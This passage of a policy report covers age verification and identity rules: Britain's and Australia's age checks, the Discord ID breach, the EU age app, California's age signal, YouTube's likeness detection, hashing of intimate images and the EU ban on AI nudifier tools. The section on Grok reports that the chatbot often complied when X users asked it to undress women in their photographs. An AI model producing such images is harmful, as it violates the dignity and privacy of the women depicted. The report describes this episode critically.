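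The best evidence that the law protects children comes from pornography sites. The ten most popular in Britain all check ages now, and 64 of the top 100 did by June 2026. Visits to popular sites fell sharply when checks became mandatory, according to The Independent's *UK porn site traffic plunges since age checks*, though some of the people who stopped visiting must have been adults. Ofcom collected more useful evidence by tracking children's own browsing. About half of the children who looked for pornography visited only sites with age checks, and they spent little time there, which suggests that the checks turned them away. But 47% of the pornography sites that children visited had no checks.

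The law has achieved much less on social media. In spring 2025, 70% of 11- to 17-year-olds recalled seeing something harmful online in the previous four weeks. The figure was 73% at the end of the year, after the new duties had begun. Four of the social media services that Ofcom studied relied first on inferring users' ages, and Ofcom suspects that some of them failed to recognise large numbers of children. Age checks may not be the whole problem, since a platform that correctly identifies a 14-year-old still has to find the harmful posts and stop recommending them.

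Some people avoided the checks with a VPN, software that can make a connection appear to come from another country. Daily users of VPN apps in Britain doubled to about 1.5 million when the duties began, then fell to 900,000 by November. The UK government says it is unclear whether children or adults caused the surge. Only 5% of children told Ofcom they had used a VPN to get past an age limit in the previous six months. Children may underreport this, but adults who did not want to show their faces could easily account for much of the increase.

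### Five million closed accounts in Australia

Platforms removed access to about 4.7 million Australian accounts in the first half of December 2025, according to eSafety's *Platforms restrict access to 4.7 million under-16 accounts across Australia*. They had removed access to another 310,000 by March, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *Australia’s new social media law beginning to have an impact*.

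These are counts of accounts, and one child can have several. eSafety also surveyed 803 children aged 10 to 15 before the law took effect and again three months after. The share with an account on a restricted platform fell from 52.4% to 42.1%. The share who had used such a platform in the past four weeks fell less, from 85.9% to 81.5%, partly because children can watch some of them without logging in.

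Most of the children who still had accounts hadn't needed to trick an age check. Half said the platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age. The account listed the child as 16 or over in 37% of cases, and 18% of the children said an age check had got their age wrong. Only 12% mentioned tricks such as make-up or someone else's ID, and 7% mentioned a VPN. Some platforms invited children who had said they were under 16 to try an age check, according to EducationHQ. By the end of March, eSafety was investigating Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube, according to Mediaweek's *eSafety puts five social platforms on notice* (2026). The law also faced court challenges, with hearings due in November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *eSafety Survey Finds Lower Share of Children With Restricted Accounts* (2026).

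Most children reported little or no change in their wellbeing. One argument for a ban, though, is that a parent cannot easily refuse a child something that every classmate has, and the survey suggests that this pressure has eased a little. The share of children who thought that those without social media were missing out fell from 43% to 36%, and the share of parents who felt pressure to go along with what other parents allowed fell from 23% to 17%. About two-thirds of parents supported the restrictions throughout. But the share of parents who did not know that their child was using social media rose from 23% to 33%. Three months was also too short, and enforcement too weak, to show what a working ban would do.

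### The Discord breach

The best evidence for the privacy case is a breach at Discord, a chat service popular with gamers. In early October 2025 the company disclosed that an intruder had got into its customer support system through an outside contractor. It later said the intruder may have seen the government IDs of about 70,000 users.

The images came from appeals. When Discord locked an account because it believed the owner was too young, the owner could appeal by sending a photograph of a passport or driving licence. The contractor's support staff reviewed these by hand, so the pictures sat in a customer complaints system alongside names, email addresses and messages to the support team. A purpose-built age checker might have deleted them within minutes. The people affected had good reason to feel badly treated, since many were presumably adults who had sent their documents only because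 Discord had wrongly taken them for children.

The intruders claimed to have far more than 70,000 ID photographs and tried to extort money from Discord. Discord called their figure false and said it would not pay. It named the contractor as 5CA, which denied that anyone had hacked its own systems.

Discord had a minimum age of 13, and asked locked-out users for ID, years before Britain or Australia required any checks, so the new laws can't fairly be blamed for the whole breach. The breach is better evidence that appeals in general can leave even a company with a careful automated check holding many users' passports.

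Discord cut off the contractor's access and stopped working with it. In February 2026, Discord announced that it would put accounts worldwide into teen settings unless it could establish that the user was an adult. It promised that face scans would stay on the user's own device and that its vendors would delete documents quickly. With the breach still recent, many users objected, and Discord postponed the plan. Jackson (2026), in *Ofcom sets out "highly effective" UK age checks for Under 16s*, notes that the exposure of users' IDs still comes up in Britain as a reason for adults to distrust age checks.

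### Ofcom's plan for checking age at 16

The British government announced in June 2026 that it would follow Australia and ban under-16s from some social media. The ban should begin in March 2027 and cover ten of the biggest platforms, according to *UK social media ban* (Stanciuc, 2026). At the government's request, Ofcom worked out how platforms could tell who is 16 and published the answer on 29 October in its *Rapid assessment of highly effective age assurance at 16* (2026).

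Only four of the seven methods can be used to check that someone is at least 16: photo ID, digital identity services, bank records, and face estimation backed by a second check. Credit cards, mobile networks and email addresses can show only that someone is at least 18, so only adults can use them. Ofcom doesn't accept age inference as a check at sign-up, but sees it as a way to find children who already have accounts, according to *Ofcom names four age checks for UK under-16 ban* (2026). Some existing users can skip the check if the platform already holds reliable information about their age, but many adults will have to take one.

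All four methods rely on photo ID, either as the check itself or as the fallback. About 94% of people aged 16 and over in the UK have a passport or driving licence, but some 150,000 people aged 16 and 17 have neither. Ofcom thinks they will probably have to get some form of photo ID, according to Telecompaper's *Ofcom recommends photo ID needed for social media age checks*. A rule that protects 15-year-olds would therefore give 16-year-olds a reason to join a government register. This is the clearest case so far of an age rule pushing people towards documents, though not a very worrying one, because most of them would have applied for a passport or licence within a few years anyway.

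The legal standard seems to matter a good deal. Australia's "reasonable steps" standard let platforms start with what they already knew about their users, and they missed a great many children. Britain's "highly effective" standard rules out that approach at sign-up and pushes platforms back towards identity documents. Even under this standard, "we should expect that motivated children will seek to bypass the restrictions," said Ofcom's chief executive, Melanie Dawes. The same companies will soon be operating under both laws, so it should be possible to see how much more ID users have to show under the stricter one and how many more children it keeps out.

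### A growing industry and its records

Many platforms buy their age checks from specialist companies, as OpenAI does from Persona, and the new laws have brought those companies a lot of work. *The Internet is starting to card everyone* (Georgia Fearn, The Star, August 2026) describes startups making millions from it. A specialist is probably safer than a support desk, but it may check faces for many platforms, so if it is careless it could expose more people than Discord's contractor did.

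Age-check companies also have reasons to keep records. Australia's technology trial found that some were building tools to let regulators or the police retrace how a particular person had proved their age, although no rule required this. The Australian government has since said that eSafety will be able to demand documents from these companies to check platforms' claims about their compliance. A company can answer such a demand with test results and policies, without keeping anyone's passport. But a company that expects to have to prove it checked people properly will be tempted to keep more data than it needs, although the Australian duty to destroy the data discourages this.

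There is also open pressure to keep more data. *Designing for Safety* (2026), from CIPL, a policy centre that had brought companies and regulators together, argues that short retention periods can make it harder to catch fraudsters and repeat offenders. It describes a dating platform that takes a video selfie from each new user, both to help establish age and to spot duplicate accounts and keep out people it has banned. The second use requires enrollment, because the platform has to recognise faces it has seen before. The feature reportedly cut users' exposure to bad actors by about 60%. Any case for keeping age checks separate from face databases has to account for a benefit of that size. The platform has not launched the feature in Europe, which CIPL blames on uncertainty about how European data protection law treats biometric data.

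## Proving age without showing identity: the EU app and California's age signal

Ofcom's plan for Britain relies on photo ID, but the European Union and California have each designed a way to keep such documents from platforms. In the EU, an approved body checks a person's age once, and the person's phone then sends websites a yes or no. In California, whoever sets up a phone or computer will enter the user's age, and the operating system will send apps an age bracket. If either design works, platforms can follow age rules without building collections of passports like the one intruders accessed at Discord.

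### How the EU app works

The European Commission presented its app in April 2026, according to Reuters' *How the EU's age-verification app for children would work* (2026). The app produces proofs of an attribute, usually that the user is over 18. It is free and open source, and member states can adapt it and choose who issues the proofs. The Commission's *Threat Model*, published in August, describes three stages.

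1. Issuance. The user proves their age to an issuer, such as a bank, a post office or a digital ID provider. They can use a national electronic ID, or scan the chip in a passport and take a selfie for comparison. Biometric Update, a trade news site, adds that a banking app that knows the user's date of birth can also vouch for them, as can staff at a service counter. The issuer then sends the phone a batch of about 30 proofs, each of which states only that the holder is over 18. Each carries a digital signature, a string of data that only the issuer could have produced and that anyone can check.
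2. Storage. The proofs stay on the phone, in secure hardware if it has any. There is no cloud backup, so someone who loses their phone has to enroll again. The recommended lifetime of a proof is three months at most, after which the user must prove their age again.
3. Presentation. When a website asks for a proof, the app shows the user which site is asking. The user approves with a PIN, fingerprint or face, and the phone sends one proof. The site checks the signature against a published list of approved issuers, without contacting the issuer.

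The issuer therefore knows who the person is but not which sites they visit, and the site receives proof that the visitor is over 18 without receiving their identity. After enrollment, the app stores no name or date of birth, and Reuters reports that the EU has no central database of ages or of who verified whom.

### How the app prevents tracking

Every signature is unique, so if a phone showed the same proof to a gambling site and a pornography site, the two companies could compare signatures and recognise the same visitor. The simple solution is to use each proof once and then delete it, which is why the issuer sends a batch.

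Even with single-use proofs, an issuer could secretly keep a copy of every proof it gave each person. If a website then handed over the proofs it had received, the issuer could match them and learn who had visited. The Commission rates this risk as low because it would take deliberate wrongdoing by a regulated organisation. That reasoning is less reassuring if a government orders the issuer to identify visitors this way, a possibility also mentioned in the threat model.

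A zero-knowledge proof lets someone prove that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Suppose a woman has a signed digital document that gives her birthday. She could use a zero-knowledge proof to convince a website that she was born before 1 January 2008 without showing it the document.

Her phone turns the statement into a mathematical puzzle that only someone with a validly signed date before 2008 could solve. It scrambles the puzzle at random and commits to the scrambled version, so that it can't change it later. The website then randomly requests either how the phone scrambled the puzzle, to check that it was the right one, or the solution to the scrambled version. Either answer alone reveals nothing about her birthday. A phone without a valid document can prepare for only one of the two requests, so it fails half the time. Its chance of passing twenty rounds, each with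 a new scrambling, is about one in a million. Practical systems replace the website's random choices with unpredictable output from a mathematical function, so the whole proof fits in a single message.

In the EU app, the issuer has already reduced the birthday to "over 18", so the zero-knowledge proof mainly hides the issuer's signature. The phone shows that it holds a genuine proof of age without sending that proof, so the site and the issuer have nothing to match.

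The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, argues in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs Aren't Age Verification Silver Bullets* (2026) that an issuer could track every use of a credential and that a government could press the issuer to cut someone off. Iain Corby, who heads an association of age-check companies, replied that these are faults of bad designs, not of the cryptography. The EU specification supports Corby on tracking, since websites never contact the issuer. But EFF is still right about government pressure, because a person refused by every issuer would lose access when their last proofs expired.

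### What is on people's phones so far

The app has lagged behind its specification. Since August 2026 the specification has required zero-knowledge proofs, with single-use proofs as a fallback for devices that can't produce them, according to the European Commission's *EU Age Verification Blueprint*. In April, Biometric Update reported that the feature was ready to activate on Android but unfinished on iPhones. EFF wrote in August that it worked only in a closed demonstration build. Anyone using the ordinary app at that point was relying on single-use proofs, which protect people fairly well against websites that pool their data but less well against an issuer that keeps copies.

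The EU app has little uptake to measure yet. In November the European Commission still listed Cyprus, Denmark, France, Greece, Ireland, Italy and Spain as pilot countries, and it had just added instructions for testing the Danish and French versions. The Commission wants all EU citizens to have access to the app by 31 December, but PPC Land, a marketing news site, points out that it cannot enforce that date and that the other twenty member states had given no timetable.

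According to EFF, a security researcher quickly built a browser extension that made the system accept the same over-18 proof repeatedly. This flaw could let children in, but it would not reveal anyone's identity. The cryptographer Peter Gutmann, responding to a similar report in *Anonymous age verification* (2026), argued that a check that solves even half the problem makes a huge difference across millions of people. Britain's age checks on pornography sites give this some support, since they seem to have turned many children away despite large gaps in coverage.

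Making the app harder to cheat can also mean collecting more data. In the version that Biometric Update described in April, the phone compared the selfie with the passport photograph and sent nothing to a server. This is good for privacy, but according to the threat model, the phone's owner can manipulate such a check, so countries should use an electronic ID instead or add a server to help verify the document and the face.

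Issuers also need to stop one adult from collecting proofs for dozens of children, so the Commission tells them to limit how many batches each person can get. This requires issuers to keep some record of the people they have already served. The Commission recommends keeping temporary logs under pseudonyms and deleting passport images immediately. An issuer that does this holds a short-lived record of who asked for proofs, which is far less than a registry of who visits adult websites.

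### California's age signal

California's Digital Age Assurance Act (AB 1043) avoids the identity check. It requires operating system providers, such as Apple and Google, to ask for the user's birth date or age when someone sets up an account on a device. Adult users should answer for themselves, and parents should answer for their children. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *California Takes Action on Youth Online Safety*, an explainer from the law firm Kelley Drye.

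The operating system then sorts the user into one of four brackets: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or 18 and over. Developers must request the bracket when someone downloads their app and treat it as the main indicator of age unless they have clear evidence that it is wrong, according to CalMatters' *AB 1043*. Fines run up to $2,500 per child for negligent violations and $7,500 for intentional ones, according to *California AB 1043*, a summary from the Free Speech Coalition, an adult-industry group.

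Earlier protective rules created the need for the signal. California already barred services from showing minors "addictive" feeds without a parent's consent, and the ban applied unless the company actually knew the user was an adult. The California Assembly's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025) says the signal lets developers comply with other state laws that require age verification. The system should create little new data, since people can already set an age on Apple devices. The main change is that many more companies will receive this data.

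In September 2026 California added laws that extend age checks to addictive feeds and AI chatbots and aim to make device-based checks the standard, according to *California child-safety laws expand age checks to addictive feeds, AI chatbots* (McConvey, 2026). For a chatbot company, the signal could solve part of the problem Common Sense Media found in ChatGPT. A child whose parent had entered her real age could no longer get the adult version of an app by claiming to be 19 at sign-up. But lawmakers removed the 2025 act's requirement to offer the signal to websites, so under that act alone she might still get the adult version in a browser.

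The bigger weakness is that nobody checks the age entered at setup. Tech Policy Press calls this the honor system and expects motivated minors to enter a false birth date. The signal should work best for young children whose parents set up their devices, and worst for a sixteen-year-old who buys a second-hand phone.

| | EU app | California signal |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the age | Official ID, bank record or similar | A date or age entered at setup |
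| Accuracy | High for the person who enrolled, who may not be the person using the phone | Depends on the honesty of whoever set up the device |
| Easiest way to lie | Find a willing adult | Type a false date |
| Who handles identity or age data | The issuer, briefly if it follows the rules | The operating system provider |
| What the site or app receives | Confirmation that someone is over the required age | One of four age brackets |

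The two systems also differ in whom they label. The EU app gives adults proof of age, and a child on an adult website has none to show. California's signal marks children by telling every app developer which users are under 13. Most developers will use this to protect children, but a dishonest one could use it to find them. The law describes the age bracket as data that does not identify anyone, which is true of the bracket alone. But an app that already has an account name and requests the signal often could work out a child's birthday from the day the bracket changes.

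Buffy Wicks, the assemblymember who wrote the bill, called it "a scalable, privacy-first approach" in *Asm. Wicks' Bill to Protect Kids Online Passes Assembly with Bipartisan Support* (2025). Her description is fair compared with face scans and passport uploads, but California achieves this privacy by accepting that many teenagers will lie about their age.

### People without papers, and adults who help children

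Every way of enrolling in the EU app depends on an institution that has already established the person's age. An adult with no passport, electronic ID or bank account may have nothing to show the issuer, a problem the cryptography can't solve. Critics also object that the app requires an Android phone or an iPhone, as reported in *L'application européenne de vérification d'âge sur les RS oblige tout le monde*.

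The EU app's designers decided to accept older phones without secure hardware, even though proofs are easier to copy from them, because excluding those phones seemed worse. Websites must also accept single-use proofs from phones that cannot produce zero-knowledge proofs. These choices help people with old phones but not people without identity documents. California's system serves that group better because it requires no documents.

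Sharing is a problem for both designs. In California, a child who borrows a parent's phone would appear to apps as an adult. The EU app asks for its own PIN, fingerprint or face each time, so an unlocked phone is not enough, but many children know their parents' PINs. An adult can also enroll on a child's phone, which gives the child about 30 checks over three months without further help. With some electronic IDs, the adult can do this from another city by sharing login codes.

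The Commission replies that the app should stop large-scale cheating, and that no remote system can stop a willing adult in the same room from helping a child. The Commission's preferred way of presenting a proof checks that the phone is physically near the browser requesting it, which makes it hard to sell age checks to strangers online. Because batches are limited, one paid adult can supply only a few phones. Tying every proof to the enrolled person's face would stop most lending, but the Commission rejected this as a disproportionate invasion of privacy. That seems right for a rule about adult websites, since catching the children these adults help would mean asking adults for a face scan at every visit.

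### When proving age becomes easy

More services may demand proof of age if the check is quick and private. When missing a minor is 19 times as bad as restricting an adult, the threshold for restricting a user is a 5% chance that they are a minor. If the app lets wrongly restricted adults through in seconds, restricting an adult might be only a tenth as bad. Missing a minor would then be 190 times as bad as restricting an adult, and the threshold would fall to about 0.5%. At that threshold, a service would ask almost everyone for proof.

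This could still be an improvement, because many small inconveniences may add up to less than a few serious ones. But R is no lower for adults who can't use the app. They face the same obstacle as before on many more websites, and there are too few of them to change the average that a company or regulator uses to decide.

In September 2026 the European Commission proposed the Kids Act, which would ban children under 13 from social media and require parent-supervised accounts until 15. It would also extend age checks to app stores, games and AI services, according to *EU Commission proposes broad scope for tiered age assurance* (Burt, 2026). Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said that with the app available "there are no more excuses" for platforms. The member states and the European Parliament must still approve the proposal.

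Any website can ask the app for proof of age, because the Commission chose not to make sites register. The Commission accepts that some sites will ask without a good reason, but argues that they learn only one anonymous fact. This is a good answer for a single request, but it doesn't address the worry that people will get used to passing a check on their phone before they can read or watch anything.

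In March 2026, 438 security and privacy researchers from 32 countries called for a moratorium on large-scale age checks until scientists had established whether the checks work and what harm they do (Ververis, 2026, *O que é preciso saber sobre a App de Verificação de idade*). Ververis also reports that some internet engineers fear age checks will grow into general identity checks, available to any government or company that can compel or buy access.

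The age proofs themselves would be of little use for that, since they contain nothing that identifies anyone. The digital identity wallets that will hold them are a more plausible route. EFF notes that these wallets will also hold passports, driving licences and financial information, so a website that can ask for an age could more easily start asking for a name. A separate EU law already requires every member state to offer a wallet by the end of 2026, but the age rules may give many people their first reason to install one.

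## Protecting real people from AI-made fakes of them

A rule against AI-made fakes protects the person depicted, who may never have used the service, whereas an age check concerns the person using it. Knowing which category the depicted person belongs to may not be enough to protect them, because a platform looking for fake videos of a particular singer has to know what she looks like.

YouTube enrolls the faces of people who want protection from AI-made fakes and searches new videos for those faces. A British charity helps people block particular images without revealing who is in them. The European Union has banned AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent, which protects people whether or not they have signed up.

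### How YouTube searches for a face

Someone who finds an AI-made video of themselves on YouTube can ask the company to remove it. The hard part is finding it, because users post hundreds of hours of new footage every minute. YouTube's likeness detection tool does the searching. The help pages of YouTube describe the process:

1. The person, who must be over 18, agrees to let YouTube look for them with biometric technology. They upload a government ID and record a short video of their face.
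2. YouTube uses the selfie video, and images of the person from their own uploads, to make a template, which is a mathematical description of the face.
3. The system scans each new video once and compares the faces in it with the templates. It does not search older videos.
4. Possible matches appear in a list. The person can request removal on privacy grounds, make a copyright claim if the video reuses their own footage, or leave it up.
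5. YouTube staff review removal requests. They may see a still from the selfie video, and they can refuse a request if, for example, the video is parody.

Since August 2026, a match can also lead to a "likeness claim", which can block a video completely. The uploader can dispute the claim on four grounds (Rijo, 2026, *YouTube adds 4 dispute categories for AI likeness claims that block videos*): the person consented, the video is parody or in the public interest, nobody altered it with AI, or it doesn't show that person.

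The selfie video gives the system a face to look for, and the ID confirms that the face belongs to the person enrolling. Without the ID check, a politician's opponents could enroll as the politician and try to have genuine footage removed. YouTube says in *Expanding likeness detection to civic leaders and journalists* that it verifies identity to prevent this kind of abuse.

To find the people who enrolled, the system has to detect every face in a new video, including children's. YouTube says it immediately discards the data on faces that match no template and cannot identify anyone who has not enrolled. This is a real limit, but the same system could search for anyone else if YouTube added their template.

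Searching also produces more false matches as the list grows. Suppose the software confuses two different people once in every ten million comparisons. With 1,000 celebrities enrolled, one face in 10,000 would produce a false match. With 3 million people enrolled, every ten faces would produce about three false matches. YouTube has not published its actual error rate. In September 2026, it added voice to the tool to make matches more accurate (Macdonald, 2026, *YouTube adds voice to likeness detection as platform expands AI impersonation protections*). A growing list may thus give a company a reason to take more measurements of each person.

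### What YouTube keeps

YouTube stores the selfie video, the person's full legal name and the face template for up to three years after they last signed in. It deletes all three if the person turns the tool off. Information from the ID also goes into the person's Google payments profile, where they can delete it separately.

YouTube's tool creates a biometric registry, though people join it by choice and can leave. This is a fairly clear case of protection leading to enrollment. YouTube already had plenty of footage of its creators, but it gives the tool as its reason for linking a face template to a verified name, which no law required it to do.

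The main controversy has been over AI training. CNBC's *YouTube’s new AI deepfake tracking tool is alarming experts and creators* (2025) reported that the sign-up process was tied to Google's general privacy policy, which allows the company to train AI models on public content, including biometric information. YouTube replied that Google had never trained models on creators' biometric data. It said it would consider clarifying the wording but would not change the underlying policy.

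Two executives told CNBC that they would not advise their clients to enroll. Both run companies that sell likeness protection, so they had a commercial interest in saying so. Still, one of them rightly noted that a high-quality recording of a face, attached to a verified name, is useful to anyone who wants to imitate that person. YouTube's help page now says that Google won't train generative models on the sign-up data without consent. A separate, optional checkbox lets YouTube use the templates to improve likeness detection.

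### Who can enroll, and who is left out

YouTube developed the tool with Creative Artists Agency, a Hollywood talent agency, and planned to test it first with actors and professional athletes. In October 2025, YouTube began offering it to members of its Partner Program, which has more than 3 million members. In March 2026, it extended the tool to a pilot group of officials, political candidates and journalists. The company's policy chief told Axios that the risks of impersonation were "particularly high for those in the civic space" (*YouTube expands deepfake detection tool to politicians and journalists*, 2026).

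In April YouTube opened its likeness detection tool to celebrities represented by talent agencies, even those without a channel (*Expanding likeness detection to the entertainment industry*, 2026). In May it opened the tool to all creators aged 18 and over, and Android Authority noted that YouTube would count almost any eligible user as a creator. On 4 December YouTube began detecting imitations of the singing voices of artists who opt in, as Diab (2026) announced in *How we're protecting and rewarding artists as AI changes music*.

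The tool is useful to some people. Mikhail Varshavski, a physician with more than 14 million subscribers, told CNBC that he uses it to review dozens of manipulated videos a week. He had earlier found a fake of himself on TikTok selling a "miracle" supplement. But eWeek's *YouTube Expands AI Likeness Detection to Celebrities* reports that YouTube has called the number of removals "very small". YouTube says creators usually look at a match and decide they don't mind it, while agents blame confusion about how the tool works. Both could be true, and neither shows how many harmful fakes the tool misses.

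Children, people without a government ID, and people in countries where YouTube doesn't offer the tool cannot enroll. Keeping children out of a face database protects them, but it means that a parent has to find a fake before reporting it. The tool also covers only YouTube. Priyadarshini (2026) reports in *After YouTube, TikTok is testing its own AI likeness detection tool* that TikTok was testing a similar tool in July 2026, so a performer who wants wider protection may have to give her face to several companies. These tools do little to help a nurse whose former boyfriend sends fake nude pictures of her to her colleagues.

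### Blocking an image without knowing who is in it

StopNCII is a free service for adults who fear that someone will share intimate images of them. NCII stands for non-consensual intimate images. The British charity SWGfL runs the service through its Revenge Porn Helpline. StopNCII collects hashes, which are digital fingerprints of the pictures, and never receives the pictures themselves.

For photographs it uses PDQ, an open-source method that Facebook released in 2019. It works in roughly this way:

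1. The victim selects a picture on her phone or computer. Software on the device reduces it to a small black-and-white grid.
2. The software measures the broad pattern of light and dark in the grid and expresses it as 256 numbers.
3. It replaces each number with a 1 if it is above the middle value and a 0 if it is below. The resulting string of 256 digits is the hash.
4. The device sends the hash to StopNCII, which passes it to participating platforms.
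5. When someone uploads a picture to one of these platforms, the platform computes its hash and compares the two.

Resizing or compressing a picture leaves its pattern of light and dark nearly the same, so only a few digits of the hash change. PDQ usually counts two pictures as a match if at most 31 of the 256 digits differ. Two unrelated pictures would differ in about 128, so accidental matches are very rare. The hash contains no name or face template, and 256 digits are far too few to reconstruct the picture in any detail.

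Hashing therefore gives a victim some protection without requiring her to join a face database. But it may miss a cropped or edited copy, and it doesn't work inside encrypted private messages, according to a guide by SWOP Behind Bars, an American group that supports sex workers. It also works only for pictures that the victim has, as Engadget's *Google will upgrade its revenge porn defenses* points out.

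This last limit matters most for AI fakes. A victim who has a copy of a fake can hash it to make it harder to share again, but she can't hash a fake that nobody has made yet. Someone could make ten fake nudes from the same holiday photograph, each with a different body and pose, and each would normally need its own hash. Hashing the photograph in advance wouldn't help, and StopNCII accepts only intimate images anyway.

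The best argument for enrollment is that a face search can catch a new fake the first time someone uploads it, because it matches the person's face rather than a known image. SWGfL plans to improve hashing by having platforms share hashes with each other once one of them has verified an abusive image. A victim would then have to report each fake only once, but she or a platform would still have to find it first.

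### Grok and the EU ban

In January 2026, users of the social network X were replying to photographs of women by asking the chatbot Grok to undress the women or put them in bikinis, and Grok often did. X first limited image generation through Grok's account on the network to paying subscribers, arguing that this would make it easier to hold abusers responsible. It then said it had stopped the account from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothes.

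X's paywall made the person requesting a picture more identifiable, through payment details, but did nothing to recognise the woman in it. The block on editing protected every real person, so X did not need anyone's name. A registry of protected faces would have been little use here, since ordinary women had no reason to enroll before strangers began digitally undressing them in photographs.

The affair helped bring about the EU ban, according to Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI ‘nudifier’ apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026). The ban has applied since 2 December 2026. It covers AI systems that generate or alter realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's explicit consent (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026). It also covers systems that produce child sexual abuse material.

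A provider breaks the rule if it designed the system to make such material, or if the system can foreseeably and repeatedly produce it and lacks reasonable safeguards. A person or company using the system breaks the rule only if they try to make such material. Large companies face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

*The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, the lawmakers' explanation of the text, lists safeguards that could meet the standard. Providers can clean their training data, train models to refuse, check prompts and outputs, and look for signs of abuse. None of these safeguards requires a list of protected people. Providers that control access to their systems may also follow up on misuse and report it. That could involve keeping records on users, as X's paywall did, although the recitals require such measures to comply with privacy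 law.

### Telling a real person from an invented one

The ban does not cover sexual images of adults who don't exist, so a system that allows those still has to tell real people from invented ones. Usually this is easy. The system can assume that an uploaded photograph shows a real person, and it can refuse prompts that name someone. At worst, it will sometimes refuse to make a sexual image from a computer-generated face, which harms nobody.

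Protecting a real woman is harder when a model invents a face that happens to look like hers. Ruling this out would require comparing the invented face with everyone's, which would take a registry of the whole population. The law requires only reasonable safeguards, so it should not push companies to build such a registry. A company can also avoid the problem by refusing to make any realistic sexual images.

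For children, the law's recitals also include wholly synthetic material in the ban, so the system doesn't have to decide whether a child in a picture exists. It still has to judge whether the person depicted looks like a child, and a wholly synthetic person has no real age to check that judgment against.

The AI Act's separate duty to label deepfakes depends even less on telling real people from invented ones. Under draft guidelines described by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, a natural-looking picture of an invented person also counts as a deepfake, so someone publishing the picture would have to label it whether or not the person exists. The Act also requires providers to put machine-readable marks on AI-generated output. This puts the mark on the fake instead of the person, though a mark alone does not show whose face someone has copied.

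### Proof of consent

The EU ban allows an adult-film performer to sell AI-made images of herself if she gives explicit consent. To rely on that consent, a company offering such a service has to know that the person clicking "I agree" is the person in the pictures, not someone who has downloaded her photographs.

For systems intended to make intimate images, the recitals call for "reliable collection and demonstration of consent of the depicted person" but don't prescribe a method. The obvious one is to check an ID and a live selfie, much as Persona does for ChatGPT's age checks, and then compare the selfie with the pictures. To demonstrate consent later, the company would have to keep some record of it. Leaking a list of people who had agreed to sexual images of themselves could do more harm than the Discord breach, in which intruders accessed passports and driving licences.

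The number of people affected should be small, because most companies can refuse to make such images. According to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026), the European Commission is consulting on guidelines for the ban until 8 January 2027. The guidelines could make the duty lighter or heavier. Less sensitive products raise the same issue. YouTube, for example, lets people make AI avatars of themselves and says it may use their recordings to verify that a real person is giving permission.

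How much identification a rule needs therefore depends heavily on its scope:

| Rule | What the system must work out | Whose identity it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Label all realistic AI-made people | Whether AI made or altered the picture | Nobody's |
| Refuse all realistic sexual images | Whether the picture is realistic and sexual | Nobody's |
| Refuse sexual images of real people | Also whether the person exists | Nobody's |
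| Allow them with consent | Also who the person is and what they agreed to | The consenting person's |
| Find every fake of one person | Whether each face in each video is theirs | That person's, with a scan of everyone else |

A broader ban on fakes can require less information about people than a narrow one. But it also places more restrictions on speech and on willing adults, so lawmakers add exceptions, some of which require identity checks again.

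### Laws that wait for a complaint

The US Take It Down Act, signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, including AI fakes. Since 19 May 2026, platforms have had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. Hashing is well suited to finding those copies because the platform already has the reported image.

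The person making the request must sign it, give contact details, help the platform find the image and state in good faith that it was published without consent. The Act does not require a passport or a face scan. A platform learns who a victim is only if she complains, and it needs no information about anyone else. But false complaints are easy to make. Critics, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation, warned that people would use the process to take down lawful material. YouTube's ID check protects better against false complaints, so a platform that receives many of them may be tempted to ask for more proof.

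Denmark's government proposed a much broader right in 2025. Its bill would amend copyright law so that people could demand the removal of realistic AI imitations of their face, body or voice, whether or not the imitations were sexual. There would be exceptions for parody and satire. People would have the right without registering, as with ordinary copyright. The government planned for the law to take effect on 31 March 2026.

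Under such a law, a Danish nurse would have the same claim over her face as a pop star. But she would have to come across a fake herself or hear about it from someone who had seen it, while the pop star's agency could enroll the star and have YouTube look for fakes. The law could cover everyone without a registry, but people who want someone else to enforce their right may still have to join one.

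## Testing AI for discrimination against protected groups

To find out whether its AI system treats Black applicants worse than white ones, a company has to compare results for the two groups, so it needs some idea of who belongs to each. Leaving race out of the system's data doesn't ensure equal treatment, because a model can use information that correlates with race, such as an address. Andrus and Villeneuve (2022) note in *Demographic-Reliant Algorithmic Fairness* that systems built this way have often turned out just as discriminatory as what came before them.

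ChatGPT's age check determines how each user is treated, so every wrong guess affects someone. A bias test, by contrast, needs only group averages. Nobody loses access to anything because a tester guessed their race wrong, so nobody has a reason to send in a document to correct the guess.

### Why companies lack the data

EU law prohibits processing data about race, religion, health and other "special categories" unless a narrow exception applies. American lenders may not discriminate by race on any loan, and mortgage lenders must record and report applicants' race. But lenders generally may not ask about race for other kinds of credit, such as car loans, as Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026) explain in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*.

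Andrus, Spitzer and colleagues (2020), in *What We Can't Measure, We Can't Understand*, interviewed 38 people at 26 organisations, most of them at technology companies and in the United States. Almost all said that access to demographic data was a significant barrier to their work on fairness. Companies that gathered their own data usually knew people's age and gender, but few outside employment, healthcare and parts of finance knew their race. "Every time we do one of these assessments, people ask, 'Where's race?'" one product manager said.

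The interviewees gave several reasons. Legal teams followed European privacy rules even at American firms, and rejected requests for data that did not seem strictly needed. Companies expected the public to be suspicious, and people often declined to answer anyway. Lawyers also worried that if a company found discrimination and had no plan to fix it, the company would have created evidence against itself.

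That last reason counts against the idea that protective rules produce registries, because fear of breaking an anti-discrimination rule discouraged companies from collecting data. The researchers found many interviewees through their own contacts, so the study is better evidence of what the obstacles are than of how common each one is.

### What the EU now permits

The EU's AI Act has always had an exception for bias testing. Originally it covered only providers, the companies that develop AI systems, and only for systems the Act classes as high-risk. They could process special-category data if this was "strictly necessary" to detect and correct bias.

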